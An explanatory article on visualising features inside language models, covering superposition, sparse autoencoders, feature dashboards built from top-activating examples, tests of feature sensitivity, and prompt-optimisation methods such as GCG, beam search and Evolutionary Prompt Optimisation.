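# Visualising features inside language models, and how to compare the methods

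## What is a feature in a language model, and what does it mean to visualise one?

A feature in a language model is a property of the current or upcoming text that the model represents internally. Examples could be "this passage is in French" or "the next word is probably a verb". The model represents a feature as numbers, usually as a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which people can't interpret just by looking at it. Visualising a feature means turning it into something a person can understand. For language models this is mostly text, such as passages that activate the feature or a one-line description of it, rather than the pictures produced for image models. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model computes its behaviour.

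### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The base version of BERT, which Google published in 2018, has 12 layers and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers.

A layer does not replace a token's vector but adds to it. This running total is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as

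$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. After the last layer, a final "unembedding" matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction.

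The value that a neuron or any other internal part produces for one token of one text is its activation.

The residual stream has coordinates too, but researchers do not usually call them neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. In the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinates from other directions. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and get the same outputs from entirely different coordinates.

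### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore look for features in directions that combine many neurons. A feature is hard to define exactly. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. They found "any function of the input" too broad, because a mixture of cat and car would count as much as cat does, and "any property that people understand" too narrow, because a protein model may rely on a chemical structure that no one has described yet. They used the third definition, a property to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own, though they admitted that it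 is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues use more testable criteria. A feature's activation must predict that the concept is present, and changing the activation must change what the model does.

Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Much evidence fits this assumption, but researchers have also found features that form curves or occupy several dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings.

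If features are directions, a model can hold more of them than it has dimensions. This is superposition, the main proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, at 120° to each other. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the dot products of the resulting vector with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so all three feature values are recovered exactly from two dimensions. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active.

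This arrangement works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom active, because they then rarely interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger spaces have room for far more features. When there are more feature directions than neurons, most directions cannot line up with a single neuron, and each neuron helps represent several features.

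Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and a polysemantic neuron does not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features are rotated 45° from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are still perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues describe another way a neuron can become polysemantic. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

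### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained after the model, that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, σ is a function such as ReLU, and $f(x)$ is a long list of activations, one per latent, nearly all of them zero. A latent's row in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ helps determine when it fires, and its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the standard form, training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

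A toy case has three dimensions and a dictionary of five latents. Suppose the second latent fires on French text and has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), while the fourth fires on cooking and has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). On a token in a French recipe the model produces the vector (3, 5.2, 1.6), which means nothing to a reader. With the biases of the decoder at zero, a good SAE would rewrite it as

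$$(3,\ 5.2,\ 1.6) = 5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$$

so that $f(x)$ = (0, 5, 0, 2, 0), or "strongly French, somewhat about cooking". The two directions overlap. Simply projecting the vector onto the French direction would give 5.96 instead of 5, and the encoder has to learn weights that correct for this. A real SAE also leaves some error.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 latents closely. Many papers also call a latent a "feature". It helps to distinguish the two terms, because a latent is meant to capture a feature but may not match one exactly. For example, an SAE can split one feature of the model among several latents.

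### What gets visualised, and which question it answers

Besides neurons and SAE latents (researchers dispute whether latents are easier to read than neurons), people visualise arbitrary directions in the model's activation space. A direction can come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the model's activations. It can also be a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They may compute a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. A direction's activation is the projection of the model's activation vector onto it.

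For each of these units, we need to find out what makes the feature activate and what it does to the output, as the answers can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. It takes both facts to suggest that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

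A feature's effect on the model's output can be much simpler to describe than the inputs that activate it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a latent in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, that makes the model produce words related to reputation. No simple pattern describes the texts that activate this latent, and describing them would require approximating everything the model computes before the latent's layer.

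The main ways of rendering a feature are these:

- Top-activating examples are passages from a corpus on which the feature reaches its highest values.
- Optimised prompts are short texts that a search procedure builds so that the feature activates strongly.
- The logit lens projects the feature's direction onto the vocabulary and lists the tokens it favours.
- Steering adds the direction to the model's activations and shows how the output changes.
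- Direct translation feeds an internal vector to a language model, often a copy of the same one, which puts its content into words.
- A description is a short statement, usually by another language model, of what the feature responds to or does.
- A map places thousands of features on a plane with related ones close together, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did for 16,384 latents.

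### From pictures to text

The word "visualise" comes from work on image models. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started with an image of random noise and picked a neuron. They used the gradient to find which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, changed the image accordingly, and repeated this many times. Without constraints, this method produces noisy patterns that excite the neuron but resemble nothing, so they added constraints that favour natural-looking images. They argued that optimising an image, unlike picking examples from a dataset, separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. According to Google Research's announcement of the article (2017), the images from GoogLeNet, the network they studied, showed edges in early layers, then textures, patterns and parts of objects in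 later ones.

Text cannot be changed gradually. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) note that a pixel can move gradually from green to red, but nothing lies between the words "green" and "red". One can adjust the token vectors instead, but the result may be far from any real token's vector. They tried a compromise, the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which feeds the model a weighted mixture of tokens and slowly forces the mixture towards a single one. Even when they started from sentences that already activated the chosen BERT neuron strongly, they could not reliably get back to the same activation. In one run the best word for the neuron was "hands", but its weight fell early on, and the procedure ended up choosing among three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. Some neurons were also so specialised that they responded to "for" and hardly at all to the tokens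 nearest to it, so the gradient gives little guidance.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be a word. For each of 924 BERT neurons, they optimised a free vector and compared it with every word in the vocabulary. The optimised vectors reached a mean activation of 42.5, against 1.3 for the best real word. But the vectors were unreadable, because their mean cosine similarity to the nearest word was only 0.124 (1 means the same direction), which is less than the similarity of "sofa" to "unit". They concluded that words capture little of what a neuron encodes. That conclusion may be too strong, because no ordinary text can give BERT such a vector, so the high activations are weak evidence of how the neurons behave on language.

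Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) had the first success on a large text-only model by searching over actual tokens, in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. They preferred the word "dreaming" because nothing about the result is visual.

### Density, diversity and locality

Latents differ a good deal in how they fire. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) chose the latents for *ContextBench*, a benchmark for methods that write activating texts, along three axes they expected to affect how hard a latent is to activate with fluent text. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) quantified these axes in *ADAPT*.

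Density is the fraction of all tokens in a corpus on which the latent is active. The other two measures use the latent's $N$ top-activating examples. If $a_i^{(j)}$ is the activation on token $i$ of example $j$, then

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_i a_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i a_i^{(j)}} \qquad\qquad \text{Diversity} = \frac{\text{number of different peak tokens}}{N}$$

The peak token is the token with the highest activation in its example, regardless of capitalisation. Locality is 1 if all the activation falls on a single token.

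Take two invented latents with four examples each. One fires on the word "harbour", the other throughout passages about beekeeping.

| Latent | Nonzero activations | Peak token | Peak ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 9, 1 | harbour | 0.90 |
| | 8 | Harbour | 1.00 |
| | 6, 1.5 | harbour | 0.80 |
| | 4.5, 0.5 | harbour | 0.90 |
| Beekeeping | 2, 3, 5, 4, 3, 3 | hive | 0.25 |
| | 3, 4, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 | swarm | 0.20 |
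| | 2, 6, 4, 3, 5 | queen | 0.30 |
| | 3, 3, 5, 4, 2, 3 | honey | 0.25 |

The harbour latent has a locality of 3.6 / 4 = 0.90 and a diversity of 1 / 4 = 0.25. The beekeeping latent has a locality of 1.0 / 4 = 0.25 and a diversity of 4 / 4 = 1. Calculating density requires the whole corpus. If the harbour latent is active on 40 tokens in a million and the beekeeping latent on 3,000, their densities are 0.00004 and 0.003.

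Cardoso and colleagues describe latents of both kinds in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. One fires on "syn" and its spelling variants, while others respond to whole contexts about Marvel films or magnets. A latent could also be local on one axis and diverse on the other, for example if it fired once on any colour word.

Locality depends on the length of the excerpts. A latent that is equally active on every token scores 0.01 in a 100-token excerpt and 0.1 in a 10-token excerpt. Diversity cannot fall below 1/$N$, and it counts different spellings as different even when they mean the same thing, so a latent for the word "dog" in five languages would look diverse. Both measures describe a latent only where it fires most strongly.

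## What do the texts that most activate a feature reveal, and what do they hide?

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually start by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They collect these top-activating examples, with a few statistics, on a page for each feature called a dashboard. Bricken and colleagues published dashboards for every latent in 90 dictionaries. In 2026, Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, let users search over 50 million latents and other vectors from dozens of models.

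### How to build a feature page

1. Choose a corpus and cut it into passages of equal length. For one latent that promotes the word "dashboard", Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens in all, from the Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Run the model over every passage. At the chosen layer, feed each token's activation vector to the SAE's encoder and record the latents' activations.
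3. For each latent, keep the passages with the highest activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took their examples from the top 20 for each latent of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model.
4. Divide the range between zero and the maximum into equal bands and draw random passages from each. Bricken and colleagues used 11 bands.
5. Cut a short window around the token with the highest activation, so that a reader sees what surrounds it. (Always centring on the peak can distort the scoring of descriptions, a problem for a later section.)
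6. Colour each token by its activation. On Anthropic's pages white means zero and the deepest orange marks the strongest activation.
7. Add a histogram of the nonzero activations, the latent's density, and the tokens that its direction makes more or less likely to come next.

*SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), an open-source program that produces these pages, started as a replica of Anthropic's and can also prepare data for Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia's help page *SAE Features*, visitors to the site can type in their own text and see at once whether the feature fires.

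Step 4 samples from bands because neither a top list nor a random sample shows the whole range of activations. Suppose a latent has a maximum activation of 11 and fires on 10,000 tokens, 8,000 of them below 1 and 20 above 10. A random sample of 22 active tokens would contain about 18 from the lowest band and probably none from the highest. Taking two tokens from each of 11 bands covers the whole range, but it gives the 20 strongest cases as much space as the 8,000 weakest. The histogram shows how common each band is.

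The more often a latent is active, the more a top list leaves out. The "dashboard" latent is active on 0.003% of tokens, or roughly 90 of the 3.1 million in the corpus. Its top twenty passages therefore contain about a fifth of its activations, or more if it fired several times in one passage. For a latent that is active on 1% of tokens, a list of the same length shows 20 activations out of about 31,000.

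### What a page costs

Running a large model over millions of tokens is expensive, but one run serves every latent at the layer. The encoder computes all their activations together, and the program only has to keep a running list of the best passages for each. On one Neuronpedia page for the model Qwen3-4B, a corpus of 2.1 million tokens serves 163,840 latents, or about 13 tokens of computation per latent. (They belong to a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input.)

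A single new direction, such as a probe, requires another run over the whole corpus, because the lists saved for other latents can't be used to find the texts that most activate it. Saving the activation vectors during the first run would avoid this, but 3.1 million tokens would take up about 13 gigabytes for each layer, at 2,000 numbers per vector and two bytes per number.

A direction's top examples may also be hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues built several probe directions by subtracting the model's activations on negative examples from those on positive ones, and ran them through the same pipeline as their latents. They could not interpret any of the directions from its top examples. The directions may have been poor, because they built each probe from only one or a few examples. A plain direction also has no clear "off" state, unlike a latent, because almost every token has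 some projection onto it.

### Weaker activations

Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only their top examples, because their other meanings appear at lower activations. SAE latents can have a milder form of this problem. One latent in their one-layer model fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic. That falls to 81% across all its nonzero activations, and to 25% where the latent is barely active. A reader who saw only the top examples would miss that about a fifth of the tokens that activate this latent are not Arabic. Still, 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so even the weakest activations are evidence that a token is Arabic.

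Templeton and colleagues found the same decline in a much larger model. For each of four latents, Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activating passages from 0 (irrelevant to the proposed meaning) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that activated a latent strongly matched its proposed meaning very well, and those that activated it weakly matched less well. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires weakly on other bridges and monuments, and one for transit infrastructure fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

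When weakly activating texts fit a feature's proposed meaning less well than the top examples, there are several possible explanations. The strength of an activation may reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how central the example is to it. In either case, the weak examples would be part of the feature's meaning. The SAE may instead have failed to separate neighbouring features, which would make the weak examples partly noise, or the proposed meaning may be slightly wrong. Reading more weak examples does not settle which explanation is right.

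One defence of top examples is that strong activations have the largest effect on the model's output. For a one-layer model this nearly follows from arithmetic, because a latent's contribution to the logits grows in proportion to its activation. Bricken and colleagues admit that for deeper models the argument rests on conjecture. When they weighted each token in the histogram by its activation, most of the Arabic latent's total came from Arabic text. Such plots, like samples from the lower bands, take little extra computation because the run over the corpus has already produced the activations. An evaluation on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread tests whether a latent's strongest examples can be used to predict which other passages activate it.

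The corpus maximum is not the feature's ceiling either, because texts built by search can exceed it.

### The choice of corpus

The examples also depend on which texts were available. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the same unmodified BERT. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The researchers represented each sentence by the final-layer vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of that vector, not MLP neurons.

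The top sentences for neuron 221 looked like good evidence for a different feature in each dataset. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described a character taking something out, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat.

To see how general this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any property they shared. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, some the ten that most activated a random direction, and some ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether it was random.

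| Type of set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The sample is small. Bolukbasi and colleagues report 25 neurons, but their counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons.

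The top examples for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though a random direction has no special role in the model. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction for anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbourhood furthest along a given direction differs between corpora. A simple linear classifier could identify the corpus of most sentences from their vectors. Unusual sentences also contributed. The most isolated 1% of the Quora questions supplied 48% of all top-ten places, though the illusion persisted without them. Annotators may also have imagined some patterns,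 as one found 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activation range into five bands and counted how often common words occurred in each. For 1.9% of the pairs of neuron and word, the count rose or fell steadily through the bands in all four corpora. Chance would produce this about 1.7% of the time in a single corpus, and almost never in all four. Looking at the whole range revealed patterns that top-ten lists can miss.

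They advise using several datasets. Keeping a separate list for each matters because the ranges of a neuron's top-ten activations overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of datasets. For the other pairs, a merged top-ten list would have come entirely from one dataset and left out the pattern found in the other.

The study covers one model and whole-sentence vectors, and it examines earlier layers only informally. SAE latents may be less prone to the illusion because they are inactive on most text, whereas every direction in BERT's space has some sentence that lies furthest along it. But a corpus can still lack the texts that matter. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the Pile and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and neither contains the chat format in which people use Claude. The top examples for one latent include interviews and scripts with labelled speakers. The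 latent also fires robustly on chats with Claude, and when the researchers forced it to a negative value, Claude described itself as a person. The top examples alone would not have suggested a link to the model's role as an assistant.

### Texts that a feature ignores

A list of activating texts can show that a feature is specific, meaning that the concept is usually present when the feature fires, but not that it is sensitive, meaning that the feature usually fires when the concept is present. For example, the Arabic latent did not fire on any of the five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the") in a random sample. A second latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

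Turner, Jermyn and Batson, in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, tested three latents from Templeton and colleagues, for brain science, transit infrastructure, and monuments and tourist attractions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each concept. Each latent failed to fire on most of the snippets where its concept was present, even highly relevant ones. The brain-science latent did not fire on a passage about the growth of axons, and the tourism latent did not fire on one about Angkor Wat. All three still ranked within the top 10% of latents for how often they fired on the relevant snippets. Other latents often fired where these did not. For example, one that fires near the word "brain" was active in many places where the brain-science latent was not.

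A test like this leaves it unclear what has failed. The latent may have missed texts that it ought to catch, or people may have given it too broad a label. In September 2025 Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed the label from the procedure:

1. Search 2 million tokens for passages that activate the latent, and keep 15 windows of up to ten tokens on each side of an active token. Ten are the strongest examples, and the other five come from a random draw that favours higher activations.
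2. Show these windows, without any description, to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the original model. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of them that activate it.

If a latent fires on seven of the ten new texts, its sensitivity is 0.7. Any nonzero activation counts as firing. In early trials the researchers also gave the writing model a description of the latent, but this made the texts less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

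Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about a million, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents left after filtering scored well on sensitivity. Of these remaining latents, 1,347 had scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, and 82 of those had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. They conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, though 82 is only 6% of the group.

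A low score could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with the examples of a latent, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent, the annotators rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". Of the 24 texts that did activate the latent, they rated 83% "indistinguishable". They rated all 16 texts written for a different latent "weakly related" or "unrelated".

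So the imitations were good by human standards. But the latent may respond to a finer distinction that neither people nor GPT-4.1-mini could detect from 15 short windows. That would not be a flaw in the latent, but the examples would still have failed to show what activates it.

The filtering makes the averages look better than they would across all latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, and those that stayed active on fewer than 90% of their shortened examples. Of the 10,000 latents, 2,061 passed. Many failed the second condition, so the short window on a feature page may leave out the context that made the feature fire.

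Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. The same trend appeared in seven kinds of SAE. One known cause of such gaps is absorption. If a dictionary has latents for both mathematics and algebra, training it to keep few latents active favours leaving the mathematics latent off whenever the algebra latent is on. The mathematics latent's top examples then look convincing but don't show that it fails to activate on algebra.

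Turner and colleagues tested latents on every text that fitted a broad label and found them mostly inactive. Tian and colleagues used close imitations of texts that had already activated a latent, and found most latents reliable. The models and SAEs also differed, but both results make sense if a typical latent responds reliably to a narrower range of texts than its label suggests.

### Adding texts that do not activate the feature

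Feature pages can address this by including texts that don't activate the feature. Random ones help little, since the "dashboard" latent, for example, is inactive on 99.997% of tokens. Near misses are more useful. These are texts that should activate the feature under a plausible interpretation of it, but don't.

Templeton and colleagues tested a latent that fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It was not specific to Python, since it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which ruled out a general detector of typing errors. It also fired on two bugs that involve no misspelling, a division by zero and an invalid input to a function. They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspected that other latents cover further kinds. The top examples alone might have suggested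 the same conclusion, but would not have ruled out the alternatives.

Near misses can also reveal errors in the researcher's test. Bricken and colleagues compared a latent for DNA sequences with a simple rule that looks for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. They showed examples of each combination of latent and rule being on or off. Where only the latent fired, the text was usually DNA that the rule had missed, for example because a space separated the groups of letters. In the case where only the rule fired, the text was also DNA, and the latent came on at the next token.

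## How can a text be built that activates a feature?

A corpus only shows how a feature responds to existing texts. Researchers can also build an optimised prompt for a chosen feature by changing a text step by step and keeping the changes that raise the feature's activation.

The task is to find

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \in V^n} f(t)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $f(t)$ is the feature's activation. A prompt has several tokens, so researchers must choose where to measure the activation. Cardoso and colleagues measure it on the last token. In *ContextBench*, the main target is the highest activation on any token, because maximising the average over the whole prompt worked less well.

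A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens. No one can try them all, so every method needs a way to guess which changes to a prompt are worth testing.

### Why gradients do not apply directly

For images, we can use the gradient to guess which small changes will activate a feature more strongly, but a token cannot change by a small amount. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tests several ways around this on a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. One part of the network predicts the next word of a caption, and another predicts what the picture shows.

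They first used the gradient to adjust the word vectors freely. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, and the nearest words did not activate the units strongly. They then optimised mixtures of words instead, which beat corpus search only when they used the Gumbel-Softmax trick.

One unit in their network predicts the word "race". The five-word phrase from the corpus that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The phrase they built, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32. It also showed that the unit responds to motorbikes, which the corpus phrase did not show.

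The same trick was unreliable on BERT, a much larger model. But Bäuerle and Wexler found that it worked fairly well for recovering a sentence from the activations of an entire layer. This suggests that the trick was unreliable partly because a single neuron may give the search little information, whereas a whole layer constrains every word of the sentence.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the prompt in real tokens throughout. It uses the gradient only to choose which replacement tokens to test.

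A model normally looks up a token's vector in a table, and a look-up has no gradient. But one can also write the look-up as a multiplication. Represent the token by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else, and multiply it by the table. This gives the same vector, and a multiplication does have a gradient. If $g_p$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the vector at position $p$, the estimated effect of replacing token $u$ with token $v$ there is

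$$\Delta f \approx g_p \cdot (e_v - e_u)$$

where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the vectors of the two tokens. One backward pass through the model provides this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 600,000 estimates. The estimate is accurate for tiny changes to the vector, but replacing a token is a large jump.

A toy vocabulary of five tokens can illustrate one swap. Each token has a vector of two numbers, $(x, y)$, and the feature's activation is their product, $xy$. The prompt is the single token "stone", with vector (1, 1) and activation 1. The gradient at that point is also (1, 1), so the estimated activation of any other token is 1 + (x − 1) + (y − 1), or x + y − 1.

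| Replacement | Vector | Estimated activation | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (5, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| harbour | (2, 2) | 3 | 4 |
| lamp | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| desk | (−2, −3) | −6 | 6 |

Suppose GCG shortlists the two tokens with the highest estimates, "river" and "harbour". It runs the model on both and keeps "harbour", because the feature's activation is 4 with "harbour" and 0 with "river". GCG never tests the best token, "desk", because its estimate was too low for the shortlist.

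The next step starts from "harbour", where the gradient is (2, 2). "River" and "stone" now have the two highest estimates, but neither has an actual activation above 4. The search is stuck, although a better token exists. Researchers call this a local minimum because their programs minimise the negative of the activation.

With a real model, GCG shortlists several hundred tokens at each position. It then builds a few dozen candidates, each made by replacing the token at a random position with one from that position's shortlist, and runs the model on all of them. The best candidate becomes the prompt for the next step.

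### What GCG prompts are made of

GCG does not favour readable text, and its prompts usually mix word fragments, punctuation and several languages. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) examined what such prompts contain. The study used GCG to build prompts that affect a model's output in the same way as an ordinary sentence. This differs from activating a feature, but the search works the same way.

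One of their models was trained on children's stories and treats each whole word as a token, which makes its prompts easier to inspect. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", GCG found a string of 19 words that starts with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop. To see which tokens mattered, the researchers removed each one and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the full stop changed them by 16.23, compared with 2.75 for "Bee" and 0.74 for "dancers".

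The same pattern appeared across their models, with one token having most of the effect and most of the others having little. Natural sentences are similar, as removing the full stop from the original sentence changed the predictions by 14.80. But the optimised prompts relied more on tokens that are rare in the training data. A simple classifier could also tell these prompts apart from natural sentences using the model's internal activations, even though both produced similar output. Unreadable prompts can therefore put the model in an unusual internal state, so they are weaker evidence of how a feature behaves on ordinary text.

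A reader of an optimised prompt needs to know which tokens to ignore. To find out, Thompson and colleagues test 32 replacements for the token at each position, instead of removing it. If even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, the feature depends on that exact token. If many replacements leave the activation about the same, the token is probably filler. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, the test showed that a neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on tokens near the end of the prompt, while one in layer 17 depended on earlier words.

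### Beam search

BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use gradients. It relies on the model's own predictions to suggest tokens. In the simplified form that Cardoso and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. Keep a set of partial prompts, called the beam.
2. For each one, draw several likely next tokens from the model's predictions and append each of them to make a new candidate.
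3. Measure the feature's activation on every candidate, keep the best ones as the new beam, and repeat until the prompts are long enough.

Cardoso and colleagues kept 128 prompts and tried 32 continuations of each, so every step tested 4,096 candidates. After ten steps they had prompts of ten tokens. Each step takes little compute, because the model run that measures a candidate's activation also gives the predictions for its next token.

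Beam search's weakness is that it can only add tokens at the end. Suppose a latent fires only on the word "harbour", and the search measures its activation on the last token. Each step moves the measurement to a new token, so the search tends towards "harbour harbour harbour". A better prompt might need a different word before a single "harbour", but beam search never changes a token it has already added.

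### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) specifically for visualising features. It extends GCG with a preference for fluent text. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here $m(t_{\le i})$ is a language model's prediction after the first $i$ tokens, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the actual next token was unlikely. The second term is λ times the prompt's average cross-entropy, where λ sets how much fluency counts. For 12-token excerpts from the Pile, this cross-entropy averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as reasonably normal text.

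One model can contain the feature and another can measure fluency, as long as both split text into the same tokens. Larger models gave prompts that were easier to understand.

The best prompt depends on λ. Thompson and colleagues found these two prompts for the same neuron:

| End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
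| "apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The less fluent prompt has the higher score until λ reaches about 0.66. No one knows in advance which value will give the most useful prompt for a given feature, so EPO searches with several at once. In the experiments on Pythia-12B there were eight values between 0.1 and 10, and the search ran like this:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
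2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole score, including the fluency term, and shortlist 512 tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with a token from the shortlist. This gives 256 candidates.
4. Run the model on all of them. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the candidate with the highest score. One candidate may win for several values.
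5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 300 rounds.

GCG is the special case with a single prompt and λ = 0.

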